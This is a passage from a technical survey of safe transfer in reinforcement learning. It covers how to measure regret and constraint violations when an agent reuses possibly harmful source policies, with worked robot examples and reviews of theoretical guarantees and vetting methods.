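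On the wet ramp, each fall adds 11 points of regret. Suppose a robot with sources falls 8 times in its first 10 trips and never again, while a from-scratch robot falls 5 times in its first 10 trips and 10 more times in the next 90. After 10 trips the ratio of their regrets is 88/55 = 1.6, which indicates negative transfer, but after 100 trips it is 88/165 = 0.53, which indicates positive transfer. The engineer should therefore fix $T$ before the test, preferably at the number of trips the robot will actually have for learning, and publish the whole curve.

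Forward transfer, the measure in the IOB paper, divides by the area above the baseline's curve, so an agent that never succeeds gets a worse score when the baseline is better. If the from-scratch learner's average success over training is 0.19, total failure scores −0.23, and if it is 0.34, total failure scores −0.52. It helps to report the raw success rates next to such a score.

### A source that is harmful in one region

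The bad sources in the A2T tests were bad everywhere, so they are easy to notice. A harder test uses a source that is good in most of the task but harmful in one region. In simulation, the engineer can take a competent policy and overwrite its actions in that region only, for example so that it always goes fast on the wet ramp. All the sources should share this flaw, because otherwise the gate can switch to a sound source, as in the blurred Pong test, and the fallback remains untested.

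The agent should then learn the task under three conditions: with the planted source, with the unchanged source, and with no source. Comparing the planted-source and no-source runs on the ramp shows whether the agent rejected the source in time. Comparing the planted-source and unchanged-source runs on the floor shows whether it rejected too much. Repeating the test with the wet ramp on one in 2, one in 20 and one in 200 trips shows how the protection weakens as the dangerous region becomes rarer.

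Another useful test is to add a source that earns more reward in the region by breaking a safety rule. A gate that learns from return will give this source more weight, which is correct if return is the only criterion. The harm will show up only in a separate count of violations. If that count is high, the agent needs a backup policy as well as a fallback.

### Logging weights by region

Averaging the planted source's weight over the whole task can hide the behavior the test is meant to detect. If the robot spends 5% of its steps on the ramp and follows the source completely there but nowhere else, the average weight is only 0.05. Separate averages for floor and ramp would be 0 and 1. These logs also help distinguish the ways a gate can fail.

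Weight isn't the same as influence, however. When the agent mixes action probabilities, the probability that source $i$ was responsible for action $a$ is

$$\frac{w_i(s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\pi_T(a \mid s)}.$$

For the partly trained robot on the ramp, the two sources had a combined weight of only 0.10 but contributed 0.085 of the 0.103 probability of going fast, so they accounted for 83% of the falls. An engineer who looked only at the weights would probably blame the fallback. For agents that add up continuous actions, a similar check is to recalculate the action leaving out one source at a time and record how much it changes.

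### Counting violations during training

A final score doesn't measure the harm done during training. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25, measured over 128 episodes after training. A learner could pass this test after breaking the limit thousands of times, so they report violations during training separately. For an agent with bad source policies, the early phase matters most because the gate hasn't yet learned to reject them.

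The total number of violations is the first thing to measure, but two agents with the same total can behave very differently. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports the point in training by which 90% of the violations had occurred. An early point suggests that the agent soon learned to avoid the danger, while a late one could mean that the dangerous region is rare or that a harmful source regained weight.

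Violations can also differ in how long they last. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. Ten separate unsafe steps and one stretch of ten have the same total, but their longest runs are 1 and 10 steps, respectively. For a robot that overheats when it overloads a motor, the long stretch is probably much worse.

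All these counts should be compared with those of an agent learning from scratch, which also violates constraints. If the agent has a backup policy, the log should also separate violations that occurred from actions the backup stopped. Otherwise, a system with harmful source policies and a good backup looks the same as one whose gate has learned to reject those policies.

### Charging for the sources

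Training the source policies also takes experience. In the Hopper tests, each source was a policy trained from scratch on another version of the robot. If each took 2 million samples, as a baseline run did, the four sources took 8 million. An agent trained on 2 million samples of the target task would then have used 10 million in total, compared with 2 million for the from-scratch baseline.

Whether to count the samples used to train the source policies depends on whether those policies already existed. In the factory that Barekatain and colleagues imagine, the older robots already have their policies, so only the new robot's experience counts. If an engineer trains sources specifically for reuse, the samples saved on later tasks have to make up for those used in training. If training four sources takes 8 million samples and reuse saves 1 million on each target task, reuse lowers the total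 only after eight tasks. A report should give both the steps on the target task and the total including source training. The total should also include the target-task steps used to try out each source.

### What zero violations prove

After training, the engineer may freeze the combined policy, run it for 300 episodes and see no violation. This doesn't show that the rate is zero. If each episode has a probability $p$ of a violation and the episodes are independent, the probability of seeing none in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

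$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 episodes, the limit is about 1%. A policy that causes a violation in 1% of episodes would still complete 300 episodes with no violations about 5% of the time.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who report operations without complications. An engineer needs 3,000 clean episodes to support a limit of one violation in 1,000 episodes, and 30,000 to support a limit of one in 10,000. If a single violation occurs in 300 episodes, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. An engineer who then fixes the fault has to restart the count, because the repaired policy is a new one and needs its own 300 episodes.

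The rule doesn't apply to episodes during training, because the policy changes between episodes. It also applies only to a single trained policy, not to the method that produced it. Thirty clean episodes from each of ten training runs are not 300 independent tests of the method, because an unlucky run could produce a policy that fails often. Even if all ten policies were flawless, the share of training runs that produce a bad policy could be as high as 26% at the same level of confidence.

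The test episodes also have to include the danger. If the ramp is wet on one trip in 200, then 300 ordinary trips include 1.5 wet ramps on average, and there is a 22% chance that they include none. In simulation, the engineer can make the ramp wet on every test trip. Three hundred wet trips without a fall put an upper limit of about 1% on the fall rate on wet ramps, or one wet-ramp fall in 20,000 ordinary trips. Without this control, the robot would need about 60,000 ordinary trips to encounter 300 wet ramps.

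## What a learned fallback guarantees and what it does not

A learned fallback guarantees that the best combined policy the agent could learn is at least about as good as the best fallback policy it could learn. The gate can score the fallback so far above the sources that the fallback makes nearly every decision, so the combined policy can almost exactly match any policy the fallback could learn. If the fallback uses the same kind of network as a from-scratch learner, adding sources doesn't lower the best result the agent could reach.

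The gate can do this easily, because the last layer of its network only has to add a large constant to the fallback's score. In MULTIPOLAR, the match can be exact, because scaling weights of 0 leave only the learned correction. The claim is false for corrections of limited size, such as the one that couldn't slow the robot down enough for the wet ramp.

### The optimum and the path to it

The claim means that good settings of the gate and the fallback exist. Training may not find them, and the agent may lose a lot of reward during training. *Attend, Adapt and Transfer* reports experiments in which the fallback converged, but does not prove that it always will.

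*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an example in which a good policy exists but can take very long to learn. An agent has to travel along a chain of states to a goal at the far end. Two of its three actions take it back and one takes it forward. With 50 states, the best policy needs about 50 steps, but an agent that picks actions at random needs about $10^{15}$ on average. A method that learns only from its own policy's experience can't improve until it has reached the goal once, and an untrained fallback is in this position. Adding a source that always steps forward would solve the problem at once, while adding one that prefers to step back would make the wait even longer than learning from scratch, even though the best possible combined policy is equally good in both cases.

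Learning can also reduce the experience an agent needs to keep improving. In another example from Kakade and Langford, an agent moves between two states and initially spends 20% of its time in the second. As it learns to stay in the first state, the fraction of time it spends in the second drops as low as $10^{-7}$, so it learns almost nothing there and its reward barely improves for millions of steps. A gate could cause the same problem by mostly selecting a source that keeps the robot on the easy floor, because the fallback then gets hardly any practice on the ramp.

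*Improper Reinforcement Learning with Gradient-based Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that softmax weights over a given set of controllers converge to the best mixture, and that the shortfall after $t$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof requires exact gradients and a finite number of states and actions. An agent that learns from experience must estimate its gradients, and *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such estimates are known for high variance.

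The controllers in these theorems are also fixed, whereas the fallback keeps changing. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) describes the problem this causes for a network that chooses among policies still in training. The network learns from stored experience of what those policies did earlier, which may differ from what they would do now. A gate trained this way could keep rejecting a fallback for mistakes it no longer makes.

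### When a mixture does no worse than its fallback

For an engineer, it is more useful to know whether the combined policy, at a given point in training, does better or worse than its fallback would alone. The *performance difference lemma*, which goes back to Kakade and Langford, gives the exact difference.

Let the combined policy $\pi_T$ act, and score each of its actions by its advantage over the fallback $\pi_B$. On average, this advantage is

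$$A^{\pi_B}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi_B}(s_{t+1})\bigr] - V^{\pi_B}(s_t).$$

Multiply by $\gamma^t$ and add up all the steps. The term $\gamma^{t+1}V^{\pi_B}(s_{t+1})$ appears with a plus sign at step $t$ and with a minus sign at step $t+1$, so all the value terms cancel except the one for the starting state. What remains is the return of the combined policy minus the value of the fallback:

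$$V^{\pi_T}(s_0) - V^{\pi_B}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_T}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A^{\pi_B}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

When the agent mixes action probabilities, the gate's weights enter directly. Write $A^{\pi_B}(s,\pi_i)$ for the average advantage of letting source $i$ choose the action in state $s$ and following the fallback afterwards. The fallback has no advantage over itself, so its own term is zero and only the $N$ sources contribute:

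$$V^{\pi_T}(s_0) - V^{\pi_B}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_T}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(s)\,A^{\pi_B}(s,\pi_i)\right].$$

Here $d^{\pi_T}$ is the distribution of states that the combined policy visits, with later visits discounted. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the lemma in this form, with the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The combined policy does no worse than its fallback exactly when the expectation on the right is zero or more.

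The wet ramp provides a check. The partly trained fallback had a value of +0.78, and sources A and B had values of −8.9 and −7.8, so their advantages over it are −9.68 and −8.58. With weights of 0.05 each, they change the return by $0.05 \times (-9.68 - 8.58) = -0.91$. This takes the value from +0.78 to −0.13, as before. (The ramp involves only one decision, so the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ drops out.)

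In a longer task, small weights add up. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a total source weight of 0.01 and an average disadvantage of 1, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99} \times 0.01 \times 1 = 1$$

unit of return. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the same weight and disadvantage cost 10 units.

A simple way to meet the condition is to give weight only to sources that do at least as well as the fallback in the current state. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that a new policy can't do worse than the old one if its average advantage is zero or more in every state. They add that estimation errors will usually make the average advantage negative in some states. Li and colleagues' IOB applies this test in each state when it picks a guidance policy, but it relies only on the critics' estimates.

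The derivation also requires that the agent draw its action from one of the policies. If it instead averages their continuous actions, as in the example with the pillar, it may take an action that none of the policies would choose. The lemma still holds in that case, but the engineer has to use the advantage of the averaged action.

The guarantee is only that the mixture does no worse than the current fallback. Early in training the fallback is close to random, so this offers little protection. The fallback also differs from the policy a from-scratch learner would have at the same point, because the two have trained on different experience. The mixture can therefore outperform its fallback throughout training and still learn more slowly than the from-scratch baseline.

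### Measuring advantages in the wrong states

The expectation is over states that the combined policy visits, and testing only the fallback doesn't cover all of them. Suppose the fallback never goes near a ledge, but a source policy with a small weight sometimes steers the agent towards it. Records of the fallback acting alone would then contain no data on how badly the source policy does near the ledge.

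Kakade and Langford bound the damage for a mixture of two policies with a constant weight. Let one source have weight $\alpha$ in every state, and let $\bar{A}$ be its average advantage in the states that the fallback visits alone. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest size of its average advantage or disadvantage in any state. Then

$$V^{\pi_T} - V^{\pi_B} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

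The second term in the brackets is a penalty for the shift in visited states. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the source looks better than the fallback by $\bar{A} = 0.5$, and $\epsilon = 1$. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.995 and the mixture could be worse than the fallback by 0.495. With a weight of 0.001, the penalty drops to 0.18 and the bound guarantees an improvement of only 0.03. Kakade and Langford state that the bound is exact for every $\alpha$ in a two-state example, so a better proof can't remove the problem in general.

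Schulman and colleagues extend the bound to policies whose weights vary by state, as A2T's do. The penalty on the return becomes $4\epsilon\gamma\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ now covers every action and $\alpha$ can be the sources' largest total weight in any state. At $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 1$, this is nearly 4 units of return, compared with about 1 in the constant-weight bound. Under either bound, tests with the fallback alone are not enough to justify giving a source much weight.

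Kakade and Langford based a learning algorithm on their bound, conservative policy iteration, which shifts only a little weight to a new policy at each update. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that neither this algorithm nor an extension called safe policy iteration yet has a version that guarantees improvement at each step when a function approximator, such as a neural network, represents the values. Limiting how fast a neural gate's weights change is therefore not enough to provide that guarantee.

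### Small weights that never reach zero

A softmax gate always leaves a bad source some weight. Suppose source A still has a weight of 0.01 on the wet ramp. It goes fast nine times in ten, so it causes a fall with probability 0.009 per visit. Over 20 visits, the chance of at least one fall from this source is

$$1 - (1 - 0.009)^{20} = 0.165.$$

Over 200 visits, the chance is 84%. To keep it below 1% over 20 visits, the gate would have to reduce the source's weight below 0.0006.

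Such reductions take the gate longer and longer, because the push on a source's score is proportional to the source's weight. Consider source A and a fallback that always goes slow, whose return is 9.9 higher than A's. If the gate follows the average gradient with a step size of 0.1, source A's weight after $t$ visits is roughly $1/(2t)$. The falls it causes become rarer, but their expected total never stops growing. It rises by about two between the 100th and the 10,000th visit, and by about two more between the 10,000th and the millionth.

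An engineer can stop this leakage by setting every weight below a threshold to zero and rescaling the rest. During training, though, a source with zero weight never acts and gets no gradient, so the gate can't learn to use it if it becomes useful again. This matters less after training. CUP avoids the leak by letting only the learned policy act.

Another way is to use a schedule that lowers the sources' influence. *An Optimal Online Method of Selecting Source Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reduces the probability of reusing a source over time, so the agent ends up following its own strategy, which the paper describes as crucial when the library contains no useful source. A schedule phases out bad sources even if the agent never identifies them, but it also phases out good ones and doesn't prevent harm early in training, when reuse is most frequent.

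### When return favours rare disasters

A gate can also follow a dangerous source because it has learned correctly. Suppose a source earns +1 per step but has a 0.5% chance at each step of a disaster that costs 100. Its average is

$$1 - 0.005 \times 100 = +0.5$$

per step. If a cautious fallback earns +0.4 per step and never has a disaster, the source has the higher return. A perfect gate gives it all the weight, and the fallback learns to copy it. The chance of at least one disaster in 100 steps is then 39%.

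Applying the performance difference lemma to reward and safety separately shows the conflict. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) states the lemma for any reward function, so it also holds for a safety cost. The source has a reward advantage of 0.1 per step and, if each disaster counts as a cost of 1, an extra cost of 0.005 per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, giving the source all the weight raises the return by 10 and the expected discounted number of disasters from 0 to 0.5. Meeting the lemma's condition for reward therefore gives no assurance about cost.

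In this example, a disaster penalty above 120 would reverse the gate's ranking, but the engineer would need to know that figure in advance. Even if a source policy has been proven safe for its own task, the proof doesn't cover the mixture, because other policies also choose actions.

### States with little or no record

The gate can learn to reject a source only after the agent has experienced the harm that source causes. In a state unlike any the agent has encountered, the weights the gate gives to the sources and the fallback depend on how its network happens to generalise. The fallback is no safer there, because it hasn't trained in that state either. If the robot encounters ice for the first time, shifting weight from a fast source to a fallback that learned to go fast on dry floors may not help.

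Rare states cause a milder version of the problem. If the ramp is wet on one trip in 200, always following source A there loses only about 0.05 points per trip on average, because $0.9 \times 11/200 \approx 0.05$. Kakade and Langford consider this insensitivity to unlikely states the fundamental problem with policy gradient learning, since an agent may need to act well in those states to get a near-optimal result.

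Kakade and Langford's remedy is a *restart distribution*, which lets the agent start from a range of states that the engineer chooses. In simulation, the robot could start half of its trips at the foot of a wet ramp. The engineer must be able to reset the agent, which is rarely possible with a real robot, and must have a list of dangerous states to start from. Kakade and Langford also warn that if the agent can represent only some policies, the best one for the restart distribution may do poorly from the usual starting states.

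### Regret with bad teachers

Some theorems do cover performance during learning, by bounding the agent's regret. *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, by Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor, combines several teachers, which serve as source policies, with a learner that starts from scratch.

The teachers' majority vote on an action in each state serves as a single "grand teacher". In round $i$, the agent follows this teacher with weight $\beta_i$ and its own policy with weight $1-\beta_i$. After each round, an existing algorithm, REGAL.C, computes a new policy. It counts how often each action led to each next state and plans for the most favourable model of the task that fits these counts within a margin of error.

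With probability at least $1-\delta$, the theorem limits the regret after $T$ steps to

$$O\!\left((1-\beta+\rho\beta)\;H\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\log\frac{|A|\,T}{\delta}}\right).$$

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $H$ is an upper bound on how much the starting state can affect the total reward in the long run. The ratio of the teacher's regret to that of REGAL.C is $\rho$, and the teacher's weight is $\beta$. A perfect teacher has $\rho = 0$, which leaves a factor of $1-\beta$. If $\rho$ is above 1, the factor is also above 1, and the agent may learn more slowly than without advice. For example, the factor is 1.9 when $\rho = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

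The theorem is weaker for bad teachers than it looks. Zhan and colleagues take $\beta$ to be the smallest weight the teacher has in any round, but a bad teacher does most of its damage in rounds where its weight is large. Their proof doesn't justify this choice, because it subtracts an upper bound where it needs a lower bound. In their experiments, the weight halved each round, from 0.5 to about 0.001. With $\rho = 10$, the smallest weight gives a factor of 1.01, and the largest gives 5.5, which is the safe figure to use.

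The ratio $\rho$ also changes with time. A fixed teacher that loses 0.1 per step has a regret of $0.1\,T$, while a learner's regret might grow as $10\sqrt{T}$. Both have lost 1,000 after 10,000 steps, so $\rho = 1$. After a million steps, the teacher has lost 100,000 and the learner 10,000, so $\rho = 10$. If a bad teacher keeps a constant weight, however small, its share of the regret eventually outgrows the learner's, so the teacher's weight has to shrink over time. Zhan and colleagues recommend exponential decay.

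The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a known limit $H$. It also assumes that the task is *weakly communicating*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states it eventually leaves for good whatever policy it follows. This rules out tasks with avoidable permanent failures, such as a robot falling and breaking.

Zhan and colleagues tested teachers that always recommended the action with the lowest value. On a combination lock, a grid of rooms and a block-moving game, agents with these teachers or with random ones earned less reward than REGAL.C without advice, but they could still reach optimal behaviour because they could also learn for themselves. An earlier method that chose only among the teachers' policies didn't learn at all when the teachers were very poor.

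### Regret when the tasks are dissimilar

In *Robust Knowledge Transfer in Tiered RL*, Huang and He (2023) prove a stronger result for an agent that learns a source task and a target task in parallel. The tasks have the same states and actions but may differ in dynamics and rewards, and the agent doesn't know how similar they are.

In each state, the target agent compares a cautious estimate of the state's value in the source task with an optimistic estimate of the value of the source's action in the target task. If the cautious estimate is at most slightly higher, and the source agent has visited the state often enough, the target agent follows the source. Otherwise it explores on its own. Each time the agent follows a bad source, it learns more about the source's action and lowers its optimistic estimate.

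Suppose the source policy recommends an action that is worth 0.9 in the source task but only 0.4 in the target task, where another action is worth 0.8. The agent's estimate for the recommended action falls towards 0.4, and once it is clearly below 0.9, the agent stops trusting the source. But if the recommended action is worth 0.4 in both tasks, the estimates agree, so the agent keeps following the source and never finds the action worth 0.8.

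Huang and He exclude this failure with a condition they call *Optimal Value Dominance*. The best achievable value in the source task must be at least about as high as in the target task, either in every state or in those that the source's optimal policy reaches. They also prove that without some such condition, even an algorithm that knows the source task completely cannot both stop accumulating regret when the tasks are identical and keep regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes in all other cases. Adding 1 to every reward in the source task satisfies the condition, but then fewer states may count as similar enough for transfer.

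Under the assumptions of the analysis, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes when the tasks are dissimilar, which is near the optimum for learning without a source. When the tasks are similar, regret stops growing. With $W$ source tasks, the bound contains an extra $\log W$ because the agent must find out which source to trust in which state.

| | Zhan and colleagues | Huang and He |
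|---|---|---|
| States and actions | finite | finite |
| Information from the sources | recommended actions | values, actions and visit counts from learning the source task |
| Main conditions | every avoidable mistake is reversible; $H$ is known | source values are high enough; each task has a single optimal policy |
| Growth of regret with unhelpful sources | about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, if the teacher's weight decays | logarithm of the number of episodes |

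Neither theorem covers A2T, which uses neural networks and a gate trained by gradients. Huang and He's agent also needs values and visit counts, which the robot's frozen policies do not provide. Huang and He's result is weakest at the start of training, when bad sources are most dangerous. The proof assumes that each early episode loses the maximum possible reward. The length of this early phase depends on the size of the task and how much good and bad actions differ, but not on the total number of episodes, so the main formula omits this phase.

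### Why regret does not limit violations

A regret bound limits falls only if every fall reduces reward, and even then the limit may be too high to be useful. On the wet ramp, a fall adds 11 points of regret, so a bound of 1,100 points allows 100 falls. Bounds in $O$ notation don't provide such a number, because they leave out constant factors. Regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes has no upper limit, so falls can continue indefinitely at a declining rate.

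Low regret does not limit the number of violations when committing them leads to more reward. Suppose the best available policy is a source policy that earns +0.5 per step despite its disasters. An agent that follows it for 10,000 steps has an expected regret of zero and causes about 50 disasters. The cautious fallback, which earns +0.4 per step, causes none and has a regret of 1,000.

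## Vetting source policies before they act

On the robot's first trip, its gate has random weights and its fallback policy makes it fall half the time, so neither protects it yet. The engineer has to protect it using what they know in advance about the source policies, the tasks those policies come from, and how much the target task may differ from those tasks.

### Optimising the worst case

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, look for a policy that will perform acceptably in a target task where the agent has no data. The engineer has several source tasks with the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics, and knows an upper bound $\Gamma$ on how much the target's dynamics differ from each source task's. One measure of this difference is *total variation*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same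 event. It ranges from 0 to 1.

For one source task, the method considers all dynamics within distance $\Gamma$ and gives each policy $\pi$ the lowest value it could have under any of them. The target is among these dynamics, so this worst-case value $f(\pi)$ is never above the true value $V(\pi)$. The agent then follows the policy $\pi_f$ with the highest worst-case value. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the target,

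$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_f) \;\le\; V(\pi^*) - f(\pi_f) \;\le\; V(\pi^*) - f(\pi^*).$$

The first step holds because $f$ is a lower bound, and the second because $\pi_f$ has the highest $f$. The agent therefore loses at most the amount by which the bound underestimates the best policy's value, so raising the bound while keeping it valid tightens the guarantee.

Each source task gives the agent a lower bound for each action. Suppose one source task gives a bound of 2 and another gives −4. A first version of the algorithm averages them to get −1, so a very different source task can make the agent too cautious. A second version takes the maximum, which is how Zhang, Jia and colleagues avoid negative transfer. If the target lies within $\Gamma$ of both source tasks, both bounds are true and the −4 adds no information. But if $\Gamma$ is too small for the first source task, the 2 may be false, and the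 algorithm still uses it. As with CUP's critic, taking the maximum also tends to select overestimates, so the algorithm needs an extra sampling step to correct for noise.

The paper tests the method on a robot that can either search for empty cans or wait for someone to bring one. A failed search drains the battery and brings a large penalty. Searches succeeded with probability between 0.85 and 0.9 in seven source tasks, but only 0.1 in the target task. Two methods without a worst-case allowance searched at both battery levels and earned little, while the pessimistic methods tended to wait. The radius was 0.8, the total variation distance between success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so it was only just large enough to include the target.

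A single radius for all actions doesn't work on the ramp. Going fast on the dry ramp is worth +5, going slow is worth +1, and a fall is worth −10. If the chance of a fall can rise by up to $\Gamma$ at either speed, the worst-case values are $5 - 15\Gamma$ for going fast and $1 - 11\Gamma$ for going slow. Going fast is still better by $4(1-\Gamma)$, so the robot goes fast for every $\Gamma$ below 1. The method allows a smaller radius for going slow, but the robot slows down only if the engineer knows that water matters less at low speed and sets the radius accordingly.

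Zhang, Jia and colleagues suggest that an engineer who knows nothing about the difference can set $\Gamma$ to 1 and still avoid severe consequences, which seems too strong. In total variation, a radius of 1 allows any action to lead to any state, so every action has the same worst-case next state. The bound still holds, but it ranks actions only by their immediate reward.

The method trains a new policy and needs access to the source tasks, for example as simulators. An engineer with a simulator of the dry ramp could also calculate the worst-case value of a frozen source policy. An engineer who has only the frozen policy can neither train the new policy nor calculate that value.

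### Judging a library from its records

The engineer may instead have a library of policies with records of what they did. Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia (2026), in *LEVER*, study how well an agent can perform with such a library and no further interaction. Their system splits a written description of the new task into subtasks and retrieves policies whose descriptions match. It ranks these policies with a model that predicts each policy's return from a summary of its recorded behaviour. If no single policy is good enough, it combines several.

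To combine policies, it adds up their action values with weights $w_i$:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a).$$

It does this only for state-action pairs that appear in the records of every policy it combines. If one of those policies never tried an action in some state, the combination can't use that action there.

The sum is correct when the discount factor is 0, because only the immediate reward counts then, and the new reward is the same weighted sum of the old ones. With a higher discount factor, each $Q_i$ is the value of taking an action and following policy $i$ afterwards, and an agent can't follow two policies at once. Computing the correct values would require planning through all the recorded transitions, which takes a lot of computation and fails where transitions are missing.

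Vitenko and colleagues tested the system on grids of 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 cells, with rewards for reaching an exit, collecting gold, avoiding hazards and pulling a lever. With a discount factor of 0, the combined policies performed nearly as well as policies trained from scratch, and sometimes as well or better, with much less computation. Results were worse when the library's policies had a discount factor of 0.99. The good results at 0 probably depend on the frequent rewards, such as one for progress towards the exit. With a reward only at the exit, a discount factor of 0 would make almost all moves look equally good.

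All the tasks in a test used the same grid, so only the reward changed. On the wet ramp, the dynamics change too, which makes the sources' records misleading. Both sources often went fast on dry ramps, so the records contain many examples of "ramp, fast" with good outcomes. As with gating by uncertainty, a check for missing data would miss this problem unless the state included a moisture reading.

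### Choosing among sources with a price on risk

When only rewards and dangers change, *successor features* let an agent evaluate a source in the target task almost immediately. The method describes each step by a list of features $\phi$, such as "entered the loading bay", and assumes that every task's reward is a weighted sum of them. The successor features $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The engineer calculates them once, in the source task. For a new reward with weights $w$, the action value is then

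$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w.$$

The agent can calculate these values for all its sources and take the action with the highest value. If the values are exact, this method, called *generalised policy improvement*, does at least as well as any single source, but it accounts only for reward.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, add a constraint. A second set of weights on the same features gives a safety score, whose expected total must stay above a threshold $\tau$. The agent chooses

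$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \bigl\{ Q_r^{\pi_i}(s,a) + \lambda\, Q_c^{\pi_i}(s,a) \bigr\},$$

where $Q_r$ is the value for reward, $Q_c$ is the value for safety, and $\lambda$ is the price of safety in units of reward. Suppose one source takes a short route through a loading bay, for a return of 10 and an average of 0.5 close encounters with workers. Another goes round the bay, for a return of 7 and no encounters. If each encounter costs $\lambda$, the short route scores $10 - 0.5\lambda$, so the robot takes the long route when the price is above 6.

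The right multiplier for safety in the combined score depends on the target task, so the agent has to estimate it. The paper bounds the loss from using the source policies. An error in the multiplier adds $2/(1-\gamma)$ times that error to the bound, the same factor as for critic errors in CUP. The bound also grows with the difference between the tasks' reward weights and between their safety weights after each is scaled by its multiplier. It limits the loss in the combined score of reward and safety, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy meets the threshold. Feng and colleagues report fewer visits to unsafe states in a grid and two robot simulations. But unless the engineer already knows the new task's weights, the agent has to learn them by acting, so it can't finish vetting the source policies before its first action.

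El Hajj Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *CAT*, argue that source policies should be trained without regard to risk, because the target task's risks aren't known in advance. Their example is a grid with a danger zone that the source tasks didn't have. An earlier method, whose sources had learned to avoid variable returns, sent the agent in the wrong direction and failed 80% of the time. Transfer that ignored risk failed about 15% of the time. One grid can't establish a general rule, but it shows that caution learned for one danger can be useless against another.

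Caution-Aware Transfer (CAT) scores source $j$ in the target task by

$$W^j(s,a) = Q^{\pi_j}(s,a) - c\,\rho(d^{\pi_j}),$$

and takes the action with the highest score over all sources. Here $d^{\pi_j}$ is the share of time that the source spends in each state and on each action, $\rho$ turns these shares into a measure of risk, and $c$ sets how much risk counts. One choice of $\rho$ is $-\log(\delta - x)$, where $x$ is the share of time in the danger zone. With $\delta = 0.5$, the value in the grid tests, the penalty before multiplying by $c$ is 0.69 for a source that never enters the zone and 2.30 for one that spends 40% of its time there. It goes to infinity as $x$ approaches 50%.

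CAT's penalty depends on the source but not on the current state. A source that is dangerous only in the loading bay gets the same penalty elsewhere in the building, where it may be the best choice. Feng and colleagues' safety value depends on the state and action, so it doesn't have this problem. CAT also measures the risk of each source acting alone, but the agent switches between sources and may spend its time in different states than any single source would.

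In ten test grids, CAT avoided the danger in almost all cases, while a version that penalised variable returns failed in several. In a simulation of a two-jointed arm with a new danger zone, CAT entered the zone much less often over 100 runs but ended slightly farther from its goal on average. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues bound the loss by

$$\min_j \left( \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert r - r_j \rVert_\infty + (4L + K)\,c \right),$$

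where the first term measures the largest difference between the target's reward $r$ and a source's reward $r_j$. $K$ limits the size of $\rho$, and $L$ limits how fast it changes. The second term remains even if a source was trained on exactly the target's reward, because a safer policy might exist. The logarithmic penalty has no finite $K$ or $L$ near $\delta$, so the theorem covers it only for policies that stay well below the limit.

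### Training a source to withstand change

An engineer who still controls a source policy's training can prepare it for different dynamics. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) train a *guide* policy to move around safely without knowing the later task. A *student* policy then learns that task with the guide's help. While training the guide, they disturb its actions, for instance by mixing in random noise with weight $\alpha$. This noise stands in for unknown changes in friction or mass, since a slippery floor also makes the robot's movements differ from the policy's commands.

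Their theorem states that there is a distance $\delta$ such that a guide that is safe under all dynamics within $\delta$ of the source is also safe in the target. The proof sets $\delta$ to the largest distance between the source's dynamics and any that the target might have, so the tested range includes the target. The tasks must have the same actions, and the engineer needs a way to translate target states into source states without losing information about safety. The theorem doesn't provide the value of $\delta$ or the amount of noise that achieves it, and it doesn't guarantee that a policy safe over the whole range exists.

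Zubia and colleagues therefore measured the effect of noise in three simulated navigation tasks. They tested 64 combinations of mass and friction, varying each between half and one and a half times its original value. The table shows the expected cost in the worst combination for guides trained with random noise, and the cost limit for each task.

| Noise weight | Task 1 (limit 5) | Task 2 (limit 8) | Task 3 (limit 25) |
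|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |

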